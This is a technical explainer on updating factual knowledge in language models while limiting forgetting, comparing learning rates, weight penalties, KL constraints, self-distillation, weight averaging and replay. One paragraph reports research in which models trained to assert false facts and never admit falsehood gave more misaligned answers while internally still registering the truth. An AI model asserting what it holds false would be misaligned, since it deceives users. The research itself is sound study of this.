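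The test was easier than real use would be, because a language model had invented the novel statements and a classifier could recognise some of them by their strange names. One described a "Floating Academia of Zephyria" that travellers reach through the Cloud Realms. A player making a real debut has an ordinary name and a club that the model knows well, so the classifier would not have this clue.

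The classes were also similar in size, whereas contradictions are probably rare in ordinary news text. Suppose one sentence in a hundred contradicts the model, and the detector flags 95% of those but also 2.5% of the rest. In 10,000 sentences, it would flag 95 real contradictions and about 248 other sentences, so only 28% of its warnings would be right. That might be acceptable if a flag only leads to a closer check. The detector also doesn't determine whether the text or the model is correct, so a true report of a transfer and a false rumour would both count as contradictions.

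### Contradictions in larger models

Later experiments on much larger models give mixed results. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues used LoRA to teach false answers, such as Lyon as the capital of France, to models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. They then counted how many facts the models got right before the training and wrong after it. In one test, they taught a batch of 100 false facts and checked only facts that shared no person, place or thing with the batch.

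| Model | Right answers turned wrong, CounterFact batch (%) | Right answers turned wrong, MQuAKE-CF batch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.9 | 89.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.5 | 9.3 |

MQuAKE-CF is another collection of deliberately false edits. Severe damage to unrelated facts is therefore not confined to small, old models. But both batches of edits contradicted what the models held, and Gemma lost eight times as many facts after one batch as after the other, so something besides contradiction must matter a great deal. The experiment had no batch of additions for comparison. It also counted only facts that the model got right before the edits and wrong afterwards, so random changes in the answers can only raise the measured loss.

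Zhang and colleagues measured a fact's popularity by how many facts in their collection had the same answer. Popular facts were more likely to turn wrong after an update to a connected fact, and updating a popular fact generally caused more errors in other facts. Similar names explained very little of this (the correlation was 0.05). By this measure, a fact whose answer is Barcelona would be at more risk than one whose answer is a small village.

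Training a large model to contradict a single fact can leave the rest of its knowledge intact. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) took 12 facts from recent news that Qwen3.6-27B held firmly and trained it with LoRA to assert a false version of each, one fact per run. The trained models showed no clear loss of knowledge, but some gave more misaligned answers (roughly, harmful or deceitful ones) to unrelated questions.

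To see which version of a fact a model still held, researchers trained a simple classifier to read from the model's internal state whether a statement registered as true. Every model stated the false version when asked, but for some models the classifier still scored the true version higher. The more strongly the classifier favored the true version, the more misaligned answers the model gave (correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of questions).

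One version of the training text came from instructing the model to assert the false fact and never admit it was false. The other described a world in which the fact was true, along with its consequences, and produced fewer misaligned answers for 11 of the 12 facts. This suggests that text mentioning Messi's new league and teammates would be a better way to teach the model about his transfer than a bare command to answer "Paris Saint-Germain". The evidence is indirect, since all 12 updates were false and none concerned an event after the model's training text ended.

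Smaller models may not adopt a fact that contradicts what they hold at all. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B on altered facts. For facts the model had not known, it gave the altered answer 55.6% of the time, the true answer 7.1%, and neither 37.2%.

### Outdated answers after an update

These experiments all used invented or false updates. Real changes are harder to test, because a model may have known neither answer. In *Carpe Diem*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023) built a test called EvolvingQA from monthly copies of Wikipedia. They trained a T5 model with 737 million parameters on the February 2023 copy and then on each month's changes up to August. For each updated fact, they recorded both the outdated and the current answer.

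After the August update, ordinary continual pretraining gave the outdated answer to 2.10% of the questions and the current answer to 2.05%. For LoRA, the figures were 2.55% and 2.54%. These scores are too low to show that the old answers survived the updates. The February model, which had read none of the later text, gave the outdated answer 2.65% of the time and the current one 2.33%. It hardly knew the old answers, and by guessing it got about as many current ones right as the updated models did. In a more informative multiple-choice version, the models had to pick between the two answers and chose the outdated one more than half the time.

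Kim and colleagues also found that passages with updated facts produced much smaller gradients than passages with new ones, and they suggest this is why the old answers persist. This seems to conflict with the larger push calculated above for Messi, but both can be true if most of the passage is familiar. For example, one edit changed where an independent Alaska would rank among the world's largest countries from 16th to 17th. The push on that one number may be large, but the model has little to learn from the words around it. Updated numbers and dates were the hardest to learn, with scores near zero.

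A benchmark from 2025 avoids some of the trouble with low scores by using larger models and facts about people. It sorts facts into stable (unchanged between September 2021 and May 2024), evolved (changed during that period) and uncharted (appearing after January 2024). These correspond closely to unchanged, updated and new facts. The table gives the percentage of single-step questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. The outdated column is the difference between two published scores, one of which also accepts old answers.

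| Method | Stable | Evolved, current answer | Evolved, outdated answer | Uncharted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 31.61 | 6.96 | 17.65 | 10.84 |
| Trained on questions, then articles | 38.58 | 10.25 | 20.94 | 17.27 |
| Retrieval | 77.90 | 48.99 | 23.71 | 72.69 |
| Retrieval, trained on articles | 77.70 | 44.05 | 28.95 | 71.45 |
| Retrieval, trained on questions | 82.85 | 57.22 | 22.14 | 78.85 |

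Training added 6.4 points on the uncharted (new) facts but only 3.3 on the evolved (updated) ones. The model's outdated answers also rose by 3.3 points. Training seems to have made the model better at answering questions about these people without replacing its old answers with the new ones. Articles about people usually cover their past, so the training text may have reinforced both the old and new answers. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern after training on questions, with current answers rising by 4.9 points and outdated ones by 5.5.

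Retrieval, in which a search system adds relevant passages to the prompt, did far better than training, but almost a quarter of its answers about facts that had changed were still outdated. Some of these errors came from the search, since the outdated share fell to 8% when the prompt contained the right sentence. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar weakness in reasoning tasks. Fine-tuned models scored about 90% when the prompt added information, but close to the 50% expected from guessing when the prompt contradicted knowledge they already held.

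When combined with retrieval, fine-tuning Llama on question-answer pairs added 8 points on evolved facts, while continual pretraining on the articles took away 5. On stable-fact questions that require several facts in sequence, retrieval alone scored 19.4%, below the unaided model's 22.2%, apparently because the search brought in irrelevant text. Adding the question-answer fine-tuning raised the score to 24.0%. A developer who already uses retrieval therefore has some reason to add this fine-tuning, especially if users ask questions that a single passage can't answer.

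### Dating facts instead of overwriting them

"Messi plays for Barcelona" and "Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain" contradict each other only because neither has a date. With dates, both are true, and the model doesn't need to erase either. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* by putting the year in front of every training sentence. Their model could then learn that Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Real Madrid when the prefix is "year: 2012" and for Juventus when it is "year: 2019". Without the prefix, a model trained on both sentences tends to split its confidence between the two clubs or favour the one that appears more often in its training data.

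Adding a date to the input of the two-weight model removes the contradiction, but training on the new fact alone still interferes with the old ones. Without a date, no weights could give fact B both its old output of 0.6 and its new output of −1, because the input was the same for both. The date can be a third input number that is 1 only when the question is about B at the new date, with a third weight that starts at 0. The weights (1, 0, −1.6) then give the right output for A, the old B and the new B. But training on the new B alone, with a step just large enough to correct its output, changes the weights to (0.52, −0.64, −0.8), which lowers A from 1 to 0.52 and the old B from 0.6 to −0.2. The developer therefore still has to include dated old text in the training.

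Dhingra and colleagues trained T5 models on news from 2010 to 2018, then updated them with a mixture of that news and news from 2019. The model trained without dates attached to its text got worse on the earlier years at every mixture they tried. The model trained with dates lost very little as long as no more than 60% of the examples were new. With an even mixture, 10,000 steps of updating brought it level with a dated model retrained on all the years for 300,000 steps.

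Adding dates modestly improved accuracy on questions about facts that change over time. The F1 score rose from 28.1 to 29.6 for the years the model had trained on, and from 19.8 to 22.2 for the two years after. The gain in those two later years came from facts that had stayed the same, since no model could predict the changes. The smallest model, with 110 million parameters, did not benefit on these questions, while the largest, with 11 billion, gained about two points. Keeping several versions of a fact takes capacity, and the advantage of adding dates also shrank slightly when the training period grew from nine years to fifteen.

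The dates are often wrong for the fact. Dhingra and colleagues used the year of publication, so a 2022 article that recalls Messi's goals for Barcelona would link him to Barcelona in 2022. Only about 4% of their news sentences named a year between 2010 and 2018, so the correct year can rarely be found in the text. A year is also too coarse to date a transfer in August. The model needs a date with each question too, so if a user asks who Messi plays for, either the application has to add today's date or the model must infer that the question is about the present.

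*TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) separates the periods more strictly by training a separate expert model on each two-year slice of text from 2013 to 2024. When a question carries a date, the system leaves out every expert whose training period ends after that date and combines the predictions of the rest. This cut errors caused by information from after the question's date by up to 15%. In principle, a developer could add an expert for each new period without changing the old ones, but the system would grow with every update. Dhingra and colleagues had earlier tried one expert per year, which used nine times as many parameters as the single dated model and scored lower on changing facts.

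Models trained without special date labels also link some facts to dates. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that certain attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words, respond to phrases such as "In 2004". Disabling them made the models worse at recalling facts for a given year but left their answers about unchanging facts intact.

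A model that stores both versions of a fact may still choose the wrong one. In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to teach a model with 3 billion parameters invented personal facts, such as a preference for Boston that later becomes one for Seattle. They gave the model the current time as a set of numbers alongside each question. In an early test, it recalled 92 of 100 facts. They then asked about 62 changed facts, once for a time before the change and once for a time after it. The relevant fact was always seven days old, an age they had kept out of the training. The model did not get both answers right for any of the 62. The original model got both answers right for 59 when its prompt contained the full dated history, and for all 62 when it contained four retrieved records.

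The test covered one small model and one time gap. A numeric clock may also be harder for a model to use than a year written in words. Still, the model had learned the values but failed to select the one that applied. For facts that change often, a developer can keep dated records outside the model, discard any written after the date in question, and put the relevant ones in the prompt.

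## Limiting how far training moves the model

Keeping fast-changing facts outside the model leaves fewer to train into its weights, but some still have to go there. The further training moves the model, the more old knowledge it puts at risk. A developer can limit this by training more gently, by penalising changes to the weights or to the answers, or by mixing the old and new weights afterwards. All of these methods protect unchanged facts, but any of them can also stop the model from learning the changed ones.

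### Learning rate and number of steps

In the model with two weights, ten steps on fact B with a step size of 0.1 remove 65% of B's error and lower A's output from 1 to 0.37. Taking more steps or larger ones would improve B further but also damage A further. The choice between them doesn't matter, because how far A's output falls depends only on how much of B's error training removes.

In language models, the size of the training steps does affect how much is forgotten. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters on conversations, each at a range of learning rates. Among models that had reached the same loss on the conversations, those trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability. This may be because larger steps shift the model's internal representations more for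 the same amount of learning. In measurements along single training steps, doubling a step roughly doubled this shift but less than doubled the reduction in loss.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose the right software tool for a request. A run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than the best run, or about one question in a test of 97, but retained 9.27 points more on a set of older abilities. When they trained the same model on chemistry questions, choosing the settings by the new-task score alone raised that score by 2.2 points and lowered retention by 7.1 points.

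The number of passes through the data had less effect in these experiments. Three passes at a low learning rate did slightly better on the new task than two, but worse than two at a higher rate. At high learning rates, forgetting began early in training, so stopping sooner would not have prevented it. In the fine-tuning runs of Gekhman and colleagues, by contrast, stopping early preserved most of the well-known facts. Those runs lasted up to 50 passes, which left far more time for gradual forgetting.

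A low learning rate can also restrict the model so much that its scores on both groups of facts stay close to those of the model before the update. Joshi and colleagues trained the model on questions from the American bar exam. The best fine-tuning run gained 23.3 points on the exam and lost 9.9 on older abilities. When they accepted only runs that lost 3 points or less on older abilities, the gain fell to 7.3 points.

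A developer can lower the learning rate only where the risk of forgetting is high, rather than throughout training. According to *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), the forgetting caused by one step is at most proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the batch's loss. The paper's schedule therefore uses lower learning rates on batches with a high loss, which reduced forgetting without reducing accuracy on the new task. This schedule may work poorly for updated facts, because the facts that most need correcting would get the lowest learning rates. A model that gives Paris Saint-Germain a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 on that answer, against 0.69 at a probability of 50%. To keep the limit on forgetting the same for both, the learning rate on the first would have to be about 2.6 times smaller.

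No single learning rate is safe for every model. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports sweeps in which the damage varied with both the model and the new task, and some updates harmed old abilities without improving performance on the new task. Searching for a good rate need not take many runs, though. Joshi and colleagues started with the smallest batch size and a middle learning rate. If the model lost more than 2 points on old abilities, they tried lower rates; otherwise, they tried higher ones. This took 4 runs per task instead of 21 and found the best settings for two of the three tasks.

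### Elastic weight consolidation

A learning rate restrains every weight, whether or not the weight matters to old facts. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, developed at DeepMind, restrains the important weights more than the others. It adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = new loss + (*k*/2) × sum over all weights of importance × (weight − old weight)²

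The penalty approximates the old loss, which the developer can no longer compute without the old training data. Earlier training ends near a minimum of the old loss, where the slope is about zero. Close to that point, the loss rises by roughly half the curvature times the squared distance. If the developer ignores interactions between weights, each weight contributes half its own curvature times its squared distance from its old value. The penalty is the sum of these terms, with importance in place of curvature. The setting *k* controls how much the old material counts relative to the new.

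Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the same formula using probability. They treat what the model learned from the old data as a prior belief about the weights. Each weight has a bell curve centred on its old value, which is narrow if the weight is important and wide otherwise.

With a single weight, the result is easy to calculate. Suppose that the old optimum is 0, the new optimum is 1, and the new loss is half the squared distance from 1. The total loss is

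½ (*w* − 1)² + ½ × *k* × importance × *w*²

Its slope is (*w* − 1) + *k* × importance × *w*, which is zero at

*w* = 1 / (1 + *k* × importance)

The table gives the result for several values of *k* when the importance is 1, so that the old loss is half the squared distance from 0.

| *k* × importance | Final weight | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
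| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

Every row is on the frontier, and changing *k* selects a different point on it without shifting it. A larger *k* preserves more of the old learning but reduces the new. No value brings both losses to zero, because the weight would have to be 0 and 1 at once.

With more than one weight, good estimates of importance can improve on a plain penalty. In the two-weight model, a weight's importance for a fact is the square of the matching input number. Fact A has the input (1, 0), so the first weight has an importance of 1 and the second has 0. Training on the new version of B can then change the second weight freely, and for any positive *k* the total loss falls to zero at (1, −2), where the model gets both facts right. A penalty that treats both weights equally does not reach this solution.

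The advantage disappears if every weight matters to some old fact. Fact C, whose input is (0, 1), gives the second weight an importance of 1 as well. With *k* = 1, the method now ends at (0.52, −0.64), the same compromise that training on all three facts together produces.

The choice of old material matters just as much for factual updates. Suppose the developer estimates importance from fact A and the outdated version of B. The importances are then 1.36 and 0.64, and with *k* = 1 the model outputs 0.69 for A and −0.29 for B, even though some weights would satisfy both facts. Similarly, a developer who estimates importance from 2019 sports reports protects the weights that produce "Barcelona" along with those that produce "Rosario". Estimating importance only from questions about unchanged facts is safer.

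Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. An equal penalty on every weight reduced forgetting of the first task but prevented the network from learning the second properly. With the importance-weighted penalty, the network learned both. They also trained agents on ten Atari games in sequence and scored them out of 10, with one point for each game played at human level. With ordinary training, their total score stayed below 1, while agents trained with the penalty learned several games.

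### Estimating importance

The usual measure of a weight's importance is its Fisher information. To compute it, the developer takes the gradient of the log-probability of an answer with respect to that weight, squares it, and averages the squares over old inputs and the model's own answers to them. A weight gets a high value if changing it slightly would strongly affect the model's answers.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities to two possible birthplaces, and one weight shifts the odds between them. If the correct one has probability *p*, the weight's importance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% confidence but only 0.0099 at 99%. Facts predicted with high confidence therefore get little protection. This is reasonable for small changes to the weight, which barely affect a confident answer. But a large change may flip the answer, and the penalty underestimates the harm because it assumes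 that the old curvature still applies.

As a shortcut, many programs use only the recorded correct answer. In the example, this gives (1 − *p*)², or 0.0001 at 99% confidence, about a hundredth of the full value. The developer would need a *k* about a hundred times larger for the same protection, so a *k* copied from another experiment may be far too small or too large.

Van de Ven (2025) compared five ways of computing parameter importance on small image classifiers in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*. On the harder of two tests, the exact calculation gave a final accuracy of 84.9%, and limiting it to 500 old examples gave 84.6%. The common shortcuts gave 83.3–83.4%, and training without a penalty gave 69.5%. The standard errors were around 0.7 points, so the choice of calculation matters much less than having a penalty. Van de Ven recommends saving time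 by using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula. But the exact formula needs a gradient for every possible answer, which is impractical for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of word pieces. Sampling answers from the model takes less computation and gave 83.8%.

Another way to save time is to reuse numbers the optimiser has already computed. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradients. In image tests, *Fishers for Free?* (2025) found that estimating each weight's importance from this average worked slightly better than using the usual Fisher estimate. Both worked much better than penalising changes to all weights equally.

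### Penalties in language models

The method needs little storage and no stored training data during the update, as Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning. A developer does need a few old examples to estimate importance. *GAIN* (2026) describes a test on GPT-2 Large that combined the penalty with LoRA and used 64 sequences after each domain of text the model learned. The table shows how the model's scores changed, and lower is better in both columns.

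| *k* | Change on the domain being learned | Final change on earlier domains |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −24.3% | +11.7% |
| 1,000 | −24.1% | +3.3% |
| 10,000 | −21.5% | −5.3% |
| 100,000 | −14.7% | −11.7% |

The first increase in *k*, to 1,000, removed most of the forgetting and reduced new learning by only 0.2 points. Each further increase improved retention but reduced learning, as in the one-weight example. Retention was best at the highest setting, where the model even improved on earlier domains, but it learned little more than half as much about the new one.

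A strong penalty can also stop learning almost entirely. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, trained a Google model with 2 billion parameters on Lithuanian web text, with values of *k* from 0 to a trillion. Without the penalty, accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests fell in English and often in Lithuanian. Intermediate values preserved English accuracy on all seven tests and improved Lithuanian accuracy on five. When *k* was above about 100 billion, the model barely changed, so its scores were nearly the same as before training.

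The improvement in both languages suggests that training without the penalty changed the model too much. Šliogeris and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, so their results can't show whether a lower rate without the penalty would have worked as well. They also estimated each parameter's importance from only one of the seven tests, although the model kept its English performance on the other six.

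### RecAdam

RecAdam, one of the methods in the GPT-2 and T5 updates of Jang and colleagues, uses a penalty that fades during training. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, designed it for developers who have no access to the original training data. Without that data they could not estimate importance, so they gave every weight the same importance. The loss at training step *t* is

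total loss = *s*(*t*) × new loss + (1 − *s*(*t*)) × (*γ*/2) × sum of (weight − old weight)²

Here *γ* sets the strength of the penalty, and *s*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))) is an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. The midpoint *t*₀ and the speed *r* are settings. With a midpoint of step 250 and a speed of 0.05, the new loss's share is 0.7% at step 150, 50% at step 250 and 99.3% at step 350.

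RecAdam also applies the penalty separately from Adam's step-size adjustment. Adam takes relatively smaller steps on weights that tend to have large gradients, so if the penalty went through the same adjustment, it would pull less on those weights than on others.

By the end, the penalty has almost no influence. In the one-weight example, the weight would go to 1 with enough training, just as it would with no penalty. Chen and colleagues intended this because they wanted good scores on the new task and didn't care about keeping the old one. Their method raised the average score of BERT, an earlier Google model, by 1.1 points on a set of language tasks, with larger gains where training data were scarce.

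The T5 results fit this design: RecAdam learned more of the updated facts than plain training did but kept barely more of the invariant ones. Stopping training before the penalty has faded would keep more of the invariant facts, but stopping much too early would leave the score on updated facts near its starting level.

### Penalising changes in the answers

Two models with very different weights can give the same answers, so some methods limit changes in the outputs instead. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which for a given prompt is

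KL = sum over answers of old probability × log(old probability / new probability)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models' predictions is zero when the predictions are identical. If the old model gives Barcelona a probability of 95% and Paris Saint-Germain 5%, and an update reverses the two, the divergence is 2.65 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

A KL penalty adds this number, times a strength *β*, to the training loss. On a prompt about an updated fact, it works directly against the update. With only these two clubs as possible answers, the loss is lowest when

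new probability of Paris Saint-Germain = (1 + 0.05*β*) / (1 + *β*)

The probability of the new answer is 81% when the penalty weight *β* is 0.25, 53% when it is 1 and 24% when it is 4. Once *β* exceeds about 1.1, the model goes back to answering "Barcelona". A model trained with too strong a penalty therefore scores well on unchanged facts but gives outdated answers about changed ones. This is another reason to record the old answer beside the new one.

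Applying the penalty only to prompts about unchanged facts targets the knowledge that needs protecting, without penalizing the model for learning the changed facts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a penalty on the new task's prompts can prevent forgetting only if those prompts are close enough to the old ones. *TMS* (2026) proves that, for answers scored between 0 and 1, the average score on old prompts can't change by more than the average of the square root of twice the divergence between the old and updated models. This guarantee is loose, since a divergence of only 0.02 nats on every prompt allows the average score to fall by 0.2.

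Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested a KL penalty on invented news about changes in the world and on biomedical articles. Models trained with the penalty lost about as much ability in instruction following, mathematics and programming as models trained with plain fine-tuning. Scores on tests of reasoning and general knowledge barely declined with either method. The abilities that declined most were those the models had gained after pretraining.

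Their own method makes KL the main objective. A frozen copy of the original model reads the beginning of an article and predicts the next sentence. The model in training has to match those predictions without seeing the beginning, so it has to absorb the article's content. For one 7-billion-parameter model, plain fine-tuning lowered scores by nearly 15 points on instruction following and over 25 on mathematics. With the new method, the model lost less than 5 points on each and learned more from the articles.

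### Training on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and a program rewards the good ones, limits how much the model changes, even without an explicit penalty. It is on-policy, meaning the model trains on its own current outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning is off-policy because the training text comes from elsewhere.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. For each method, they trained dozens of versions with different settings on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, to trace the trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on older tests, while with fine-tuning, old abilities declined as the new-task score rose. The difference was largest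 in mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting rose with the KL divergence between the original and updated models, measured on the new task alone. In a small image model, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34–58%. In language models, the divergence explained 71%. This suggests that a developer could predict damage to old abilities without testing them. Shenfeld and colleagues had no explanation for why a shift on the new task should harm those abilities.

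A small example shows why on-policy training changes a model less. Suppose a model answers a question in three ways, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and only the first two are correct. Training the model on its own correct answers moves the probabilities towards 67%, 33% and 0%. Fine-tuning it on text that always uses the second wording moves them towards 0%, 100% and 0%. The divergence from the old model, measured over the new model's answers, is 0.11 nats in the first case and 1.20 in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that filtering a model's answers in this way gives the closest distribution to the original in which every answer is correct. On the chemistry task, training only on the model's own correct answers worked much like full reinforcement learning.

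The same property makes the method unsuitable for most changed facts. If the model gives Paris Saint-Germain a probability of one in a million, it will almost never produce that answer, so there is almost nothing to reward.

### Self-distillation and its critics

Self-distillation gets around this by giving the answer to a copy of the model, which acts as the teacher. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the online form of the context distillation that O'Neill tried on invented facts. The teacher's prompt includes a worked example, while the student's prompt contains only the question. The student learns from text it generates itself, but the teacher provides information the student didn't have.

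The base model solved 42% of the tool-use problems, and the teacher solved all of them with the right example in its prompt. The teacher diverged from the base model by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the same examples. Because the teacher was closer to the base model, Shenfeld and colleagues expected training toward it to cause less forgetting.

They also used Wikipedia articles to teach a 7-billion-parameter model about natural disasters of 2025. The model scored zero before training because these facts were new to it. The strict score requires every detail to be right. The indirect questions depend on the new facts without naming them.

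| Method | Strict accuracy (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continual pretraining on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Correct article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

Self-distillation took about four times as long as fine-tuning, and its success depends on how well the model uses examples in its prompt. On chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with fine-tuning, while models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did 4 and 7 points better. O'Neill's runs on twenty facts in a row were less favourable to self-distillation, because varied training text preserved more than online distillation did.

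Several 2026 experiments cast doubt on whether on-policy training prevents forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the new task, which can favour aggressive fine-tuning runs. Joshi and colleagues instead chose settings by the sum of learning and retention. The table shows points gained on the new task and points lost on older abilities.

| New task | Fine-tuning: gained / lost | Self-distillation: gained / lost |
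|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.7 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

Most of the gap on the first two tasks disappeared. Self-distillation remained better on the bar exam and worked across a wider range of learning rates, which helps developers who can do only a few trial runs. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared distillation on a model's own outputs with distillation on fixed text. The best average accuracies were 72% and 73%. At the same learning rate, training on fixed text caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison, but the learning rate had a larger effect than the source of the text.

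A teacher that has been shown an example can also move the student further than necessary. With the three wordings, for instance, a teacher shown the second will give it a higher probability than the first, although both are correct. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) shows mathematically that such a teacher adds more divergence than learning the task requires, and therefore extra forgetting if forgetting grows with divergence.

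Self-distillation can also preserve old abilities but fail to teach the new task. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on tool use. With self-distillation, the model's average on five older tests stayed at 65.98%, but its tool-use score fell from 52.57% to 35.05%, a failure that measuring retention alone would have missed. Fine-tuning without self-distillation raised the tool-use score to 65.98% and lowered the older average by two points.

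Zhu and colleagues also tried news questions from after the models' training, and concluded that self-distillation is ineffective where a model starts with almost no knowledge. This conflicts with the result on natural disasters, but the models and training questions also differed, and it isn't clear which difference matters. A plausible reason for the failure is that a student with no knowledge writes wrong answers, and the teacher's word-by-word corrections to a wrong answer are a poor guide. Zhu and colleagues' alternative keeps the informed teacher but has the student follow the correct answer instead of its own. On tool use, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 71.1% with this method, compared with 62.9% after fine-tuning and 60.8% after self-distillation. On older tests, it kept slightly more of its performance than with fine-tuning, but less than with self-distillation.

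### Averaging the old and new weights

A developer can also train without any restraint and then move the model part of the way back:

averaged weight = (1 − *a*) × old weight + *a* × new weight

The share *a* ranges from 0 (the old model) to 1 (the new model). In the one-weight example, a share of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.5, the same as a penalty with *k* × importance equal to 1. In the two-weight model, averaging the weights before and after the step on B gives (0.52, −0.64). A single step of half the size gives the same result, as does an equal penalty on both weights with *k* = 1. Averaging cannot produce (1, −2), because that point is not on the line between the old and new weights.

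The practical advantage of averaging is that *a* can be chosen after training. Testing a new learning rate or penalty requires another training run, while testing another value of *a* requires only a new average and an evaluation. One run therefore produces a curve of scores on unchanged and changed facts.

Averaging too far towards the old model brings back outdated answers. Suppose the old model gives Barcelona 95%, the new one gives Paris Saint-Germain 95%, and the log-odds between the clubs change evenly along the line between the models. The clubs are tied when the new model's share is 0.5, and at 0.4 the averaged model gives Barcelona 64%. At that same share, an unchanged fact that fell from 95% to 80% during the update would be back at 91%. The model would therefore score well on unchanged facts despite having lost its new answer. Real networks are not linear, so their scores may not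 change evenly along the line, and finding where the answer flips requires testing.

*Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) lists model merging, which includes averaging, among the existing remedies for forgetting, but that alone isn't evidence that it works for changed facts.

Self-distillation uses averaging in a related way. The teacher's weights are usually a running average that moves a small fraction of the way towards the student's weights after each step. If that fraction is 1%, the original weights still make up 37% of the teacher after 100 steps, but at 5% they make up less than 1%. Zhu and colleagues found that their version of the method was stable at fractions up to 5%, but that training collapsed at large fractions, when the teacher followed the student too closely. The old weights steady the training target, but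 they are not averaged into the student, which is the model people finally use.

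## Mixing old material into the new training text

Replay mixes old text into the new training text, so that training on old facts can repair the damage from training on new ones. Penalties and weight averaging, by contrast, keep a model near its old state without further training on old text. With replay, the developer has to decide what share of the text should be old, which passages to use, when to use them, and whether to take them from storage or have the model generate them. Old text contains the outdated answers that the update is supposed to replace, so a careless choice of passages can undo part of the update.

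In the model with two weights, alternating between the unchanged fact A and the new version of B was a form of replay. The weights ended at (1, −2), where both outputs are right. The share of steps spent on A affects only how long this takes. With small steps, giving A 10% of them instead of 50% makes the last part of the error shrink about three times more slowly. Replaying the outdated version of B changes the endpoint. If the old version gets a fifth of the steps on B, the output for B settles at 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.68 instead of the correct −1, however long training lasts.

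### How replay changes where training ends

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, worked out a similar result for a very simple language model. The model has one layer and a table of scores for how strongly each input token supports each possible answer. Given "John Smith's major was", it adds up the scores for those tokens, weighted by attention, and turns the totals into probabilities.

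Training moves a token's scores towards values set by how often the token appears with each answer in the current training text. If every John in the old text studied mathematics and every John in the new text studied law, training only on the new text will eventually make the scores for "John" favour law, whatever they were before. The model forgets what the old Johns studied because they share a token with the new ones.

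An importance-weighted penalty barely limits changes to a score whose importance is near zero. Wang and colleagues argue that a token's old associations survive only if all its scores are important, which they consider unrealistic for a model that stores many facts. In their analysis, the penalty therefore slows forgetting but does not change the final result.

Replay changes the frequencies themselves:

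frequency the scores move towards = new share × frequency in new text + old share × frequency in old text

With 80% new text, the scores for "John" settle at 80% law and 20% mathematics, and the surname lets the model tell one John from another. Wang and colleagues say that replay also makes the scores fluctuate more around these values, and they expect this fluctuation to strengthen the old facts further.

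The theory assumes that every answer is a single token, that sentences follow templates, and that the table learns much faster than the attention weights. It also leaves out the layers that hold about two-thirds of the parameters in an ordinary language model. The claim about penalties depends on some importances being close to zero. In the earlier example with one weight, a penalty did change the endpoint, because that weight was important.

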